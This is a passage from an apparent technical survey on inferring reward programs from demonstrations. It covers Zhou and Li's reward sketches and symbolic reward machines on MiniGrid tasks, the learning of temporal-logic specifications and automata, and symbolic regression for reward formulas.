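$$D_t = \frac{e^{f(s_t,a_t)}}{e^{f(s_t,a_t)} + e^{l_t}}.$$

This has the form of the discriminator used in adversarial IRL, except that $e^{l_t}$ replaces the policy's probability of the action. The program takes the place of the learner whose behaviour the discriminator is trained to recognise. Wherever $f$ and the program agree, $D_t$ is one half.

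Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the algorithm records a batch of trajectories.
2. The program with the most probable hole values, which are the mean of the Gaussian, assigns rewards to these trajectories. A standard reinforcement-learning method uses them to improve the policy.
3. The sampler draws 16 sets of hole values, and each of the 16 resulting programs assigns its own rewards to the same trajectories.
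4. The neural reward takes a training step that makes the discriminator more accurate.
5. The sampler takes a training step towards hole values that make the discriminator less accurate.

Step 5 needs the trajectories that an agent pursuing each program would produce, but the algorithm trains only one agent, however many programs the sampler draws. Zhou and Li therefore reweight the current agent's trajectories, using the same importance weights that they use to estimate $Z$. The weight of each trajectory $\tau$ is $e^{l(\tau)}/\pi_A(\tau)$, divided by the sum of these values over all the trajectories. Suppose the agent takes route A in nine runs out of ten and route B in the other, and a candidate program gives a reward of 0 for A and 2 for B. Before the division, each of the nine A runs has a weight of $e^0/0.9 = 1.11$, for a total of 10, and the one B run has a weight of $e^2/0.1 = 73.9$,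 which is 88% of the sum. The maximum-entropy model gives B exactly this probability when the only choice is between routes with rewards of 0 and 2.

The example also shows a weakness, since a single run has most of the weight. Zhou and Li prove that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of trajectories grows, provided the policy gives every action some minimum probability. Their bound worsens as the least likely trajectory becomes less likely, so it tends to be worse for long trajectories, whose probabilities are products of many factors below one.

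A remaining problem is that a hole inside a condition has no useful gradient. In the DoorKey sketch, suppose unlocking is worth 0.5. With $?_3 = -0.25$, the agent is penalized for two closings, 0.5 in total. With $?_3 = -0.26$, the program skips the second penalty, and the total falls to 0.26. A slightly harsher penalty nearly halves the total, which cannot happen when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

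The algorithm avoids differentiating the program by differentiating the sampler instead. If $J(l)$ is the score of program $l$, and $q_\varphi$ is the Gaussian with parameters $\varphi$, then

$$\nabla_\varphi \, \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q_\varphi}[J(l)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(l_k)\, \nabla_\varphi \log q_\varphi(l_k).$$

This is known as the score-function gradient, and it uses the program only to compute $J(l_k)$. For example, suppose a program has a single hole whose Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Two draws, 0.5 and −0.5, receive scores of −1 and −3. The gradient of $\log q$ with respect to the mean equals the draw itself, so the estimate is $\frac{1}{2}(-1 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.5) = 0.5$. The mean therefore moves up, towards the draw that scored better.

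Zhou and Li penalise the sampler only when its mean breaks a constraint, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every value and so some draws can always break one. They give this penalty a weight of 100 million. The discriminator is also sensitive to the absolute level of a reward. Matching the expert's action probabilities would require every reward to be negative, but in a sketch a negative number means a punishment. The sampler therefore learns an extra constant, which the algorithm subtracts when it scores a program and leaves out when it trains the agent. Counting past events does not depend on the holes, so the algorithm scans each trajectory once and then inserts the 16 sets of values.

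### Guards, counters and a noisy reward

An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward when an event triggers a transition. In a *symbolic reward machine*, as Zhou and Li define it, a transition has a *guard*, which is a condition on the whole trajectory so far, and a function that computes the reward from that trajectory. The guard and the function may both contain holes. If no guard is true, the machine stays in its current state and normally gives zero reward.

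KeyCorridor, the second task, shows what guards are useful for. The agent has to search several rooms for a key, unlock another room, put the key down and pick up a ball. A reward for every opened door would encourage it to go on opening doors forever, and no reward at all would give it little reason to search. The machine therefore counts the doors that the agent has opened before finding the key. It rewards the $n$-th opening only if

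$$n\,(?_8 - ?_5) + ?_2 > 0,$$

where $?_5$ is the reward for opening a door, $?_8$ the penalty for a pointless move such as closing one, and $?_2$ the reward for finding the key. If these are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, the first two openings earn 0.1 each. When the agent finds the key, the machine deducts what it has already paid for doors, so the key earns 0.3. The whole search is worth 0.5 however the agent conducts it.

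In ObstructedMaze, the third task, most doors are locked and blocked by a ball, and the keys are hidden in boxes. Once the agent unlocks a door, the machine retroactively cancels the rewards for exploring since the last unlocking and rewards the steps that made this unlocking possible, such as opening the right box, picking up the right key and moving the ball out of the way. The 2021 sketch for this task did the same.

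The 2022 paper also changes how the holes learn from the demonstrations. The neural reward $f$ now takes the reward's place in the standard discriminator, opposite the policy's action probability. Zhou and Li connect $f$ to the program by treating it as a noisy reading of the program's rewards, with the same random error added at every step of a run. Under this assumption, the mismatch between the two is proportional to

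$$\sum_t \big(l_t - f(s_t, a_t)\big)^2.$$

The neural reward learns to separate the demonstrations from the agent's trajectories while staying close to the program's reward, and the sampler adjusts the hole values to shrink the squared difference between the two rewards. The program is thus a readable approximation of the reward the network extracts from the demonstrations. The sampler no longer has to reweight trajectories, though it still uses the score-function gradient.

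This design limits what the demonstrations can determine. As in adversarial IRL, training is at equilibrium when $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. An expert who reliably picks up the key, unlocks the door and steps onto the goal takes all three actions with probability near one, so near equilibrium $f$ would be close to zero for each of them. The demonstrations would show that all three are better than closing the door, but only the constraints could rank the goal above the key.

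### Results on three MiniGrid tasks

Both papers use 10 demonstrations per task, recorded in a small version of the environment. They measure success by the default reward, which is at most 1 per run and is earned only by finishing the task. They mainly compare their methods with GAIL and GAN-GCL, two adversarial methods that learn from the same demonstrations without a sketch, and with agents trained directly on the default reward.

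In the 2021 experiments, GAIL and GAN-GCL had returns close to zero on DoorKey and also failed on KeyCorridor. Zhou and Li reported no results for them on ObstructedMaze. In the 2022 paper, which included that task, both methods stayed near zero on all three tasks. Agents trained alongside the sketch or the symbolic reward machine reached high returns on every task. They also needed fewer environment steps than agents trained on the default reward, including those that used AGAC, an exploration-driven method with the best previous results on the two harder tasks.

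Zhou and Li then reduced the number of demonstrations and tried the completed programs in larger environments without collecting new ones.

| Task | Demonstrated in | Reused in | Demonstrations needed, 2021 | Demonstrations needed, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 8×8 grid | 16×16 grid | 1 | 1 |
| KeyCorridor | 7×7 grid | 10×10 and 16×16 grids | 1 | 1 |
| ObstructedMaze | 2 rooms | 9 rooms | about 6 | 1 |

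On ObstructedMaze, the 2021 method did about as well with 6 demonstrations as with 10, but its performance fell sharply with fewer than 6. The 2022 method reached a return of at least 0.7 with just one demonstration. This is less surprising given that the sketches have only 5 to 12 holes and the constraints already determine most of the signs and much of the ordering.

In the larger environments, agents trained with the completed programs also learned faster than agents trained with the default reward. The programs refer to events rather than positions, so they still apply when the rooms move. However, Zhou and Li note that the KeyCorridor program rewards at most a fixed number of door openings, so it should transfer only to environments with a similar number of doors.

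In their 2022 work, Zhou and Li designed three machines for ObstructedMaze. The one that did best in the two-room maze did worst in the nine-room maze, so someone who could test only in the small maze would probably have chosen the wrong machine. Zhou and Li suspect that it did badly in the large maze because revising rewards after each unlocking leaves too few rewards there. They reported a different machine as their main transfer result.

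### What happens without the inferred values or the constraints

To find out whether the demonstrations mattered, Zhou and Li filled the holes with random values that satisfied the constraints, three times per task.

In the 16×16 DoorKey grid, agents trained on the 2021 sketch with random values still learned faster than agents on the default reward, though more slowly than with inferred values. In the 10×10 KeyCorridor grid, random values were worse than the default reward. In the nine-room maze, agents with random values kept up early in training, but their performance then tended to decline. The gap between random and inferred values was larger for the symbolic reward machines. KeyCorridor agents learned nothing with random values but reached high returns with inferred ones, although they needed about as many steps as agents on the default reward.

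Removing the constraints produced a similar pattern. On DoorKey, both methods could find workable values from demonstrations alone, but training was slower. On KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, the 2022 method failed without constraints.

Weaker constraints were often enough. Zhou and Li dropped every inequality that compared holes and constrained only the holes' signs, as in "dropping an unused key must not earn points". The 2021 method then trained less steadily on KeyCorridor but still beat the default reward. The 2022 method did about as well as before on both harder tasks and needed fewer steps on KeyCorridor. Zhou and Li conclude that the full constraints had excluded some good values. Adding inequalities to help the search can therefore also hurt it, although they give a guarantee that someone can check.

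### How much of the answer the sketch contains

The person who writes the sketch has arguably already done most of the inference. That person chooses the events, writes their detectors, divides the task into stages and decides which parts of the history matter. The ObstructedMaze program even specifies which earlier steps lead to an unlocked door. If a demonstrating agent also avoided a certain corridor, no values filled into the DoorKey sketch could express that. GAIL and GAN-GCL had none of the information in the sketch, so the comparison with them shows only that a sketch and its inferred values together work better than having neither.

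Zhou and Li argue that the right reward values depend on facts about the environment that a designer doesn't know. They describe an automaton in which an agent can go from the start, A, to completion, B, either directly or through an intermediate state, C. Suppose an untrained agent completes the task directly 1% of the time and reaches C 50% of the time, but gets from C to B only 0.5% of the time. The route through C then succeeds 0.25% of the time, a quarter as often as the direct one. Rewarding C as progress would keep the agent on the worse route, while rewarding only B would give it almost no guidance. The reward for C has to reflect these probabilities, and demonstrations provide some information about them.

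One experiment in the 2022 paper separates the two contributions. On KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li first trained agents with an ordinary reward machine and hand-picked reward values, from 1 for the target to −0.1 for closing a door. After five million steps, the agents had achieved nothing. Adding counters and guards, with the same values, produced some success. Changing two of the values by 0.1 each improved the results further, and the inferred values gave the best result.

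The structure therefore made the difference between failure and some success, and the values accounted for much of the further improvement. This fits the results with random values, which were tolerable on DoorKey and useless on KeyCorridor. Bad numbers can make a good sketch useless, but the demonstrations only helped set the numbers and never chose any of the structure. That is a much smaller achievement than working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Zhou and Li name the effort of writing sketches as the main thing left to reduce.

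The experiments also lack an obvious comparison, with an ordinary numerical optimiser that fills the holes by trial and error. Such an optimiser would have needed no demonstrations, because the default reward was available in every task to score each attempt. Inferring the values from an expert's demonstrations has a clear advantage only where no such measure of success exists.

### Sketches written by language models

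Since then, language models have taken over much of the writing of reward structure, but choosing the numbers has remained difficult. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) found that reward code from a language model often had values too poor to train the best policy. Updating those values during training gave faster learning, better final performance or both. *R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) treated searching for a reward function's structure and adjusting its parameters as two separate problems.

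Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, apply the same split to a humanoid robot performing tasks it wasn't trained on, such as rotating a box on the spot. A language model writes a program in stages, each with its own reward and a condition for moving on. An optimiser called CMA-ES then tunes the weights and thresholds. Like Zhou and Li's sampler, it draws values from a Gaussian and shifts the distribution towards those that do well. Xu and colleagues tune every proposal before judging it, because a good structure can fail with poor weights. This is practical because a fixed controller turns each new reward directly into movement. Each proposal takes 192 simulated runs, whereas older methods had to train a policy.

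InterEvolve supports Zhou and Li's claim that the numbers in a reward program should be searched for separately. It generates the sketch automatically and scores programs with a fixed set of success checks, so it needs no demonstration of the new task and does not infer the reward from an agent's trajectories.

Sapora and colleagues instead keep the demonstrations and drop the hand-written sketch. Their language model writes the constants along with the rest of the code. In their program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the weights on the state variables are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, all round numbers.

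Work on automata has developed separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses Zhou and Li's term "symbolic reward machine" for a different construction. Its guards are logical formulas over the current environment state instead of the whole trajectory, so it doesn't need a separate function to label events. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine itself instead of assuming a known structure, and does so without access to the machine's states or rewards.

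## Inferring automata and formal task specifications

Zhou and Li's method requires a person to specify the structure of the reward program. Other researchers have tried to infer this structure: which events matter to the agent, what order they must happen in, and which must never happen. Most of them simplify the problem by inferring a *Boolean specification* instead of amounts of reward. This is a reward program that takes a whole trajectory and returns 1 if the agent did the task and 0 otherwise.

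### What a reward on the current state cannot express

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues explain the need for such specifications with a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot must reach a yellow tile to recharge, without touching a red one, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile, it gets wet and must dry off on a brown tile before recharging.

The robot receives the same Markovian reward on the yellow tile whether it arrives dry, wet or by way of lava. A designer who knows the task can add "is wet" and "has touched lava" to the state to distinguish these cases, but someone inferring an unknown task does not know which facts to add. Storing the entire history instead makes the number of states grow exponentially.

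"Never" causes a second problem, because an agent maximising a sum of rewards can make up for breaking a prohibition by earning reward elsewhere. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues ran maximum-entropy IRL on the simpler task of recharging while avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharge tile from the grid, the same reward led the agent into the lava.

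As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose recharging is worth 1 and touching lava carries a penalty of 0.4. A short cut that touches lava at step 2 and reaches a recharge tile at step 3 is worth $0.69^3 - 0.4 \times 0.69^2 = 0.14$. A safe recharge tile four steps away is worth $0.69^4 = 0.23$, so the agent goes there instead. If that tile disappears and the next safe one is eight steps away, the safe route is worth only 0.05 and the agent crosses the lava. A penalty of 0.6 would have prevented this. In the first grid, however, every penalty above 0.22 leads an optimal agent along the same safe route, so its demonstrations there cannot distinguish a penalty of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

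### Order and "never" in three notations

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ always holds, $\mathbf{F}\,p$ that it holds at some point, $\mathbf{X}\,p$ that it holds at the next step, and $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ that it holds until $q$ does. "Never touch lava" is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg \text{red}$, and "don't open the door before picking up the key" is $\neg \text{door}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{key}$.

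Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues use operators that look backwards: $\mathbf{H}\,p$ ($p$ has held at every step so far), $\mathbf{P}\,p$ (it has held at least once) and $p\,\mathbf{S}\,q$ (it has held ever since $q$ last did). The robot's whole task is then

$$\mathbf{H}\,\neg\text{red} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{P}\,\text{yellow} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{H}\big((\text{yellow} \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{brown})\big).$$

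The last part requires that whenever the robot touches a blue tile, it must visit a brown tile before stepping on yellow. The run "blue, brown, yellow" passes, but "brown, blue, yellow" fails because the robot gets wet after visiting brown and doesn't dry off before reaching yellow.

An automaton needs four states for this task if the run ends at the first successful recharge: dry, wet, recharged and failed. Blue takes the robot from dry to wet, and brown takes it back. Yellow leads from dry to recharged but from wet to failed, and red always leads to failed, which the robot cannot leave. Reward machines can also include such a failure state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for example, defines them with a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure.

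A regular expression describes the acceptable runs as strings. With the letters W for a plain white tile, B for blue, N for brown and Y for yellow, it is

```
(W|N|B(W|B)*N)*Y
```

where `|` means "or" and `*` means "any number of times". Every visit to water has to end on a brown tile before the string can reach Y. Red has no letter in the expression, so a run that touches lava cannot match.

Yes-or-no specifications are also easy to combine. Joining two of them with "and" requires both to be satisfied, whereas the effect of adding two numerical rewards depends on their scales and the discount factor. Yes-or-no specifications cannot directly express a goal such as running as fast as possible, though Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues point out that "win the race" is often an adequate substitute.

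### Comparing demonstrations with random behaviour

The likelihood for yes-or-no rewards compares $\bar\varphi$, the share of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate $\varphi$, with $\tilde\varphi$, the share of random runs that would satisfy it. A demonstration that satisfies the candidate is $\bar\varphi/\tilde\varphi$ times as likely as it would be by chance.

Suppose random actions reach a yellow tile in half of all runs but reach it dry in only one run in twenty. If every demonstration reaches the tile dry, each is twice as likely under "reach yellow" as under random actions, and 20 times as likely under "reach yellow dry". Five such demonstrations are therefore 100,000 times as likely under the stricter candidate as under the looser one. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues exclude candidates that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would, and give the rest equal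 prior probability.

Counting how many demonstrations satisfy a candidate is quick, but computing $\tilde\varphi$ is in general an intractable counting problem. They compute it with a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that merges equivalent parts of the calculation, at about 0.4 seconds per candidate. Their search is designed to do this as rarely as possible:

1. They arrange the candidates in a *lattice*, in which one candidate lies below another if every trajectory that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. "False", which accepts nothing, is at the bottom, and "true", which accepts everything, is at the top.
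2. The search starts at "false", works upwards and counts the demonstrations that each candidate accepts.
3. If a candidate directly below accepts just as many, the search skips the present one. The narrower of the two always scores at least as well.
4. Otherwise the search computes $\tilde\varphi$, scores the candidate and keeps the best one found so far.

In the experiment, the robot already had the rules about recharging and lava, and had to learn the rule about water from five demonstrations. A small grammar over the four colours produced 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search computed $\tilde\varphi$ for 172 of them, took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the last part of the formula above. Combined with the known rules, the learned rule still forbids lava after the recharge tile disappears.

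The comparison with the numerical reward is uneven, though, because the maximum-entropy method had to learn from demonstrations how bad lava is, while the specification method was given the rule "never touch red". The experiment shows that a logical rule still applies when the environment changes, but not that the method would have inferred this rule from the demonstrations.

### Searching when nobody can list the candidates

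A lattice of 930 formulas fits in memory, but there are infinitely many automata over the same colours. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues search them with Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), which turns the problem into one of learning from labelled examples and makes up the labels. Each round has three steps:

1. An algorithm finds the 20 smallest automata that agree with the examples collected so far, and DISS draws one of these, favouring the smaller ones.
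2. A planner works out how a maximum-entropy agent would pursue this automaton's task, and so at which points the demonstrations are surprising.
3. DISS samples a trajectory that departs from a demonstration at such a point and reverses its label. If the automaton accepts an attractive route that the demonstrator passed up, for example, DISS records that route as a failure.

In one demonstration, the robot slips onto a water tile and then detours to a drying tile. If the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, the direct route would also succeed, so the detour would be hard to explain. DISS labels the direct route a failure, and an automaton can separate the two routes by recording that the robot touched water. Such labels are guesses, and some are wrong, so the search sometimes accepts a worse automaton and returns every ten rounds to one of the best so far.

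Given the lava and recharge rules and a single unfinished demonstration, DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. With two complete demonstrations and no rules, it found the rule about drying and, after about 15 rounds, that touching lava is a permanent failure. This is better evidence than the 930-formula experiment that demonstrations can reveal what an agent must never do. Enumerating automata by size did much worse in both cases. The best automata still differed from the true one, mostly in transitions that mattered little within the planner's 15-step horizon.

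*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses genetic programming to search for linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas that explain an agent's trajectories. The search keeps 100 formulas as expression trees and varies them by mutation and crossover for 50 generations. It scores each formula on its number of symbols and on its *violation cost*, the smallest discounted number of time steps that must be deleted from a trajectory to make the formula true. It subtracts the cost expected from random behaviour, so a formula that any behaviour would satisfy gains nothing. For the formula "always clean", violation cost distinguishes a robot that keeps a room clean on 99 steps out of 100 from one that never does, whereas a yes-or-no score would fail both. The search returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both scores.

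In the first test, an agent could try to reach a good state but succeeded only 1% of the time. Its target was the formula "always good", and it reached the good state once in three ten-step demonstrations. When Kasenberg and Scheutz scored the states the agent visited, 18 of 20 searches returned "always false", but all 20 kept the correct formula when they scored its choice of actions. When success is rare, the score therefore has to credit the agent's attempts.

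In the second test, the target formula for a vacuum-cleaning robot was $\mathbf{G}((\mathbf{X}\,\text{vacuum})\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{roomClean})$, roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The search generated this formula but never kept it, because "the room is always eventually clean" was shorter and had a better violation cost (−216.9 against −215.8). The target probably had a worse violation cost because the demonstrator had to stop vacuuming to recharge its battery, which violated the target. A longer search would not have helped, since the true formula would still have scored worse.

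Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that even simpler formulas, such as "the room is always clean", describe the behaviour better than the target does. They also concede that ordinary IRL could represent both targets as rewards on states, so the tests show little about goals that depend on order. With the action-based score, the second test took about nine hours a run.

Shah and colleagues made the search manageable by restricting the hypothesis language. Each of their formulas joins three kinds of clause with "and":

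- a condition that must always hold, such as keeping away from a threat
- a subtask that must happen eventually if the situation calls for it
- a pair of subtasks of which one must come before the other.

Inference then means choosing which clauses to include. The task of setting a dinner table with eight pieces and one centrepiece to avoid has about 200 million possible formulas, even if the ordering has to consist of separate chains. Shah and colleagues draw 10,000 samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves from formula to formula and visits the probable ones most often. This gives a probability for each formula, which a robot can use to judge how sure it should be about the task.

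In a simulated navigation task with five places to visit, three of them in a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. On the dinner-table recordings, the prior that favoured shorter chains always placed the true formula in the top five. For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran an earlier method, TempLogIn, which builds formulas clause by clause. It finished in 33 minutes with three clauses but missed the temporal rules, and it did not finish within 24 hours with five.

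The templates in this restricted language cannot express the rule about water. An ordering clause such as "no yellow until brown" is permanently satisfied once the robot has been on brown, so a robot that dries off, gets wet again and then recharges would still satisfy it.

### Regular expressions and labelled failures

The search is simpler when a person can label failures as well as successes, because each failure directly rules out some candidates. Fu and colleagues write every run as a string of interactions. In their crafting game, W stands for wood, I for iron, S for the crafting station and G for a gem, so the intent "collect wood and iron in either order, make a tool, then collect at least one gem" is the regular expression `(WI|IW)SGG*`.

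The method gives each letter a weight of 10, each joining of two pieces 5, and each "or" or repetition 20. The string `WISG` therefore has a total weight of 55, and the full intent 135. The method returns the lowest-weight expression that fits all the labels, so a successful run `IWSGG` would rule out `WISG`. Fu and colleagues gave a further operator, "optional", a weight of 100 because their tasks did not need it, which helped the search somewhat.

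The search algorithm comes from Lee, So and Oh, who wrote it for students' automata exercises. It builds expressions piece by piece, simplest first, and abandons an unfinished one when no completion can work. For example, if an expression would reject a known success even when its missing piece is allowed to match anything, the search can drop it and every expression that would have been built from it.

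Fu and colleagues trained on 6, 10 or 14 labelled runs and tested in new layouts. The regular expressions identified successful runs better than two neural networks did on most of ten tasks. On more than half of the tasks, the networks did no better even with twice as much data. The expressions also did better in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game where some successful runs include unnecessary steps, such as fetching an extra onion. Every method did worse on five further crafting tasks that regular expressions describe inefficiently, such as visiting wood, iron and the station once each in any order, but the expressions still did best.

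Their system could request more labels, favouring runs to which it already assigned a high reward. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, choose the queries more carefully. Their learner lists every LTL formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels so far, and there can be 5.1 million of them. It compares its current hypothesis with a rival formula, constructs a run on which the two disagree and queries a teacher about whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two. The learner stops when no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis.

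With a simulated teacher, this procedure identified all 36 target formulas. After ten initial labelled runs, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more in grid and taxi environments. It needed fewer in those environments partly because they make some runs impossible, and formulas that differ only on those runs count as the same, as P1 and P2 did behind the locked door. The teacher never made a mistake, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol.

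### Inferring the event labels as well

All these searches start from events that somebody has already named and can detect.

| Method | Event labels supplied by a person | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice search | four tile colours | lava and recharge rules, grammar, model of the environment |
| DISS | tile colours | model of the environment |
| Genetic programming | room clean, battery dead, the last action taken | model of the environment |
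| Clause templates | each piece in place, hand too close to the centrepiece, pieces that the meal requires | list of possible clauses |
| Regular expressions | a letter for each object, or its size, colour and shape | success or failure of each run |
| Distinguishing queries | a few named events per environment, such as reaching the goal | answers about chosen runs |

The inferred specification depends heavily on the features the robot is given. A robot with no "wet" feature can still infer that water matters, but only because someone gave it a sensor for blue. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, a 2025 paper, notes that earlier work on temporal goals in reinforcement learning mostly relied on a given specification, observable events, or both.

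*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the labels and the automaton together. The same authors' earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, recovers a reward machine when the labels are known. The new method needs a model of the environment, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the agent's *history policy*, which gives the probability of every action after every sequence of environment states. It receives no labels, rewards or machine states, and it assumes that the agent is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense.

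If an agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, the reward machine must have been in a different state each time. For example, a robot that heads for the pickup point on one visit to a cell and for the drop-off point on the next must have made progress that its location doesn't reveal. Shehab and colleagues collect such pairs of histories and pass them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver assigns a label to each cell and a next machine state to each combination of machine state and label, so that the two histories in each pair end in different machine states. The earlier paper's method can then infer the rewards.

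Histories longer than $|S|\,u^2$ steps provably add no further constraints, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u$ is the maximum number of machine states. With 16 cells and at most four machine states, the bound is 256 steps. The inferred machine is guaranteed to explain the same behaviour, but it may differ from the one the agent was built with.

In practice, nine steps were enough for two tasks on a 4-by-4 grid. The first was to carry items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone, and the second was to patrol four areas in order. The solver returned 12 solutions for the first task and 36 for the second, and all were the true machine under different names. These counts correspond to machines with three and four states, respectively, and four labels in each task.

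Even at nine steps, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs of histories, taking up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore added queries. They start with histories of six steps, which leave 1,152 possible machines, and sample up to 200 of these. They then look for pairs of longer histories that about half of the sampled machines send to the same state and the other half send to different states. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, every machine that sent them to the same state is wrong.

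With 250 such pairs for each added step, only the true machine remained by 13 steps in 29 of 30 trials. Pairs chosen at random still left 378 candidates on average. The queries cut the memory for the pairs to about 0.15 gigabytes and the running time from two hours to one.

The queries reduce computation, but each one still requires the agent's exact action probabilities after a history it may never have gone through. Recorded trajectories can only estimate these probabilities. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundational step and suggest using such estimates next. DISS, which used colour labels, needed one or two demonstrations, whereas inference without labels has so far required almost complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour.

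## Symbolic regression for reward formulas

A yes-or-no specification suits a task that an agent either completes or fails, but it suits a walking robot less well, because the robot's reward may vary gradually with its speed, height and motor effort. A formula can express such a reward, and symbolic regression searches for both the structure and the constants of the formula.

### How the search works

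*Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (Makke and Chawla, 2023) defines symbolic regression as a method that starts from pairs of inputs $x_i$ and target values $y_i$, a library of operators, and a loss such as the squared error $\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2$. Every formula $f$ the library can build is a candidate. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and the numbers 1 and −1 are enough to build every polynomial with integer coefficients.

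Search programs usually store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Suppose an agent moves along a line, and someone has measured its reward at five positions:

| Position $x$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $y$ | −4.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −3.9 |

Genetic programming keeps a population of trees, discards those that fit badly and varies the rest:

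- *Mutation* replaces a random part of a tree. In $c \cdot x$, it might replace $x$ with $x \cdot x$, which gives $c \cdot x \cdot x$.
- *Crossover* moves a part of one tree into another. Moving $x \cdot x$ from $3 - x \cdot x$ into $c \cdot x$ gives the same result.
- *Constant fitting* adjusts the numbers and leaves the structure alone. For $c \cdot x \cdot x$, the best value is $c = \sum x^2 y / \sum x^4 = -34/34 = -1$.
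- *Simplification* rewrites $-1 \cdot x \cdot x$ as $-(x \cdot x)$, which has one node fewer.

PySR, an open-source program, uses all four on several populations at once, as Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, explain. It returns a trade-off curve, made up of the formulas that fit best at different lengths, where length is the number of nodes in the tree. For the five measurements, the curve would include these formulas:

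| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $-1.98$ | 1 | 2.89 |
| $-(x \cdot x)$ | 4 | 0.01 |
| a fourth-degree polynomial | 17 | 0 |

The polynomial passes through every point only because it also fits the measurement errors. A user would normally choose $-(x \cdot x)$, since the polynomial's 13 extra nodes barely improve the fit. A prior on program length leads to the same choice by setting in advance how much each extra symbol lowers a formula's prior probability.

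A larger library can make the search worse. Makke and Chawla fitted weighted sums of library functions to 20 points from $x + x^2 + x^3$. They recovered the formula exactly when the library contained only powers of $x$, but got only an approximation after adding functions such as sine and the exponential.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) searches this space by training a neural network to generate formulas and making the better ones more probable.

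### Trajectories contain no reward values

All of this requires the $y$ values, but a demonstration records only where the agent was and what it did, not what reward it received.

Researchers fitting a formula to a *policy* don't have this problem, because a trained network supplies a target for every state. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) fits formulas to the probabilities a neural policy assigns to its actions. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) uses PySR to turn neural controllers into short algebraic expressions.

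Symbolic regression can also fail when the reward values are known. The manuscript *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* applies the program AI Feynman to states labelled with their rewards. In two mazes where the reward was the negative distance to the goal, the program recovered the formula exactly. When the reward was $e^{-\text{distance}}$, it returned $0.1\,e^{\cos \Delta x + \cos \Delta y}$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances to the goal along each axis. The two functions had similar values on random samples, and agents learned to navigate more efficiently with the recovered one. But because the cosine repeats, the recovered formula gives the same reward 6.28 units from the goal along either axis as it does at the goal.

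The same manuscript tests AI Feynman on rewards that four people assigned by hand to recorded runs of a robot arm. On small sets of late training runs, the method recovered the distance reward in one of three tasks. On larger but noisier sets, it succeeded in the other two tasks and failed in the first. When the data included the early runs, in which the robot often barely moved, it learned nothing useful.

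IRL needs some substitute for the missing values. Researchers have tried or proposed three, but none has had a full test on demonstrations:

| Substitute for reward values | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Score each formula by the behaviour it produces | On demonstrations for temporal logic and Python code. For arithmetic formulas, only with the environment's own reward as the score |
| Train a neural reward, then fit a formula to its outputs | On demonstrations, but only with a structure that a person had fixed |
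| Solve for the objective and the optimal behaviour together | For polynomial costs, on computed optimal behaviour. The general version is only a proposal |

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have used symbolic regression to recover a free-form arithmetic reward from an agent's demonstrations. The closest recent work, by Sapora and colleagues, infers reward code from demonstrations but uses a language model instead of random changes to expression trees.

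### Scoring a formula by the behaviour it produces

Genetic programming can use any fitness function, so likelihood or discriminator loss can replace the squared error. Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly scored temporal-logic formulas by violation cost. Researchers experimenting with arithmetic rewards have instead tried to find rewards that help an agent learn a task whose measure of success is already known.

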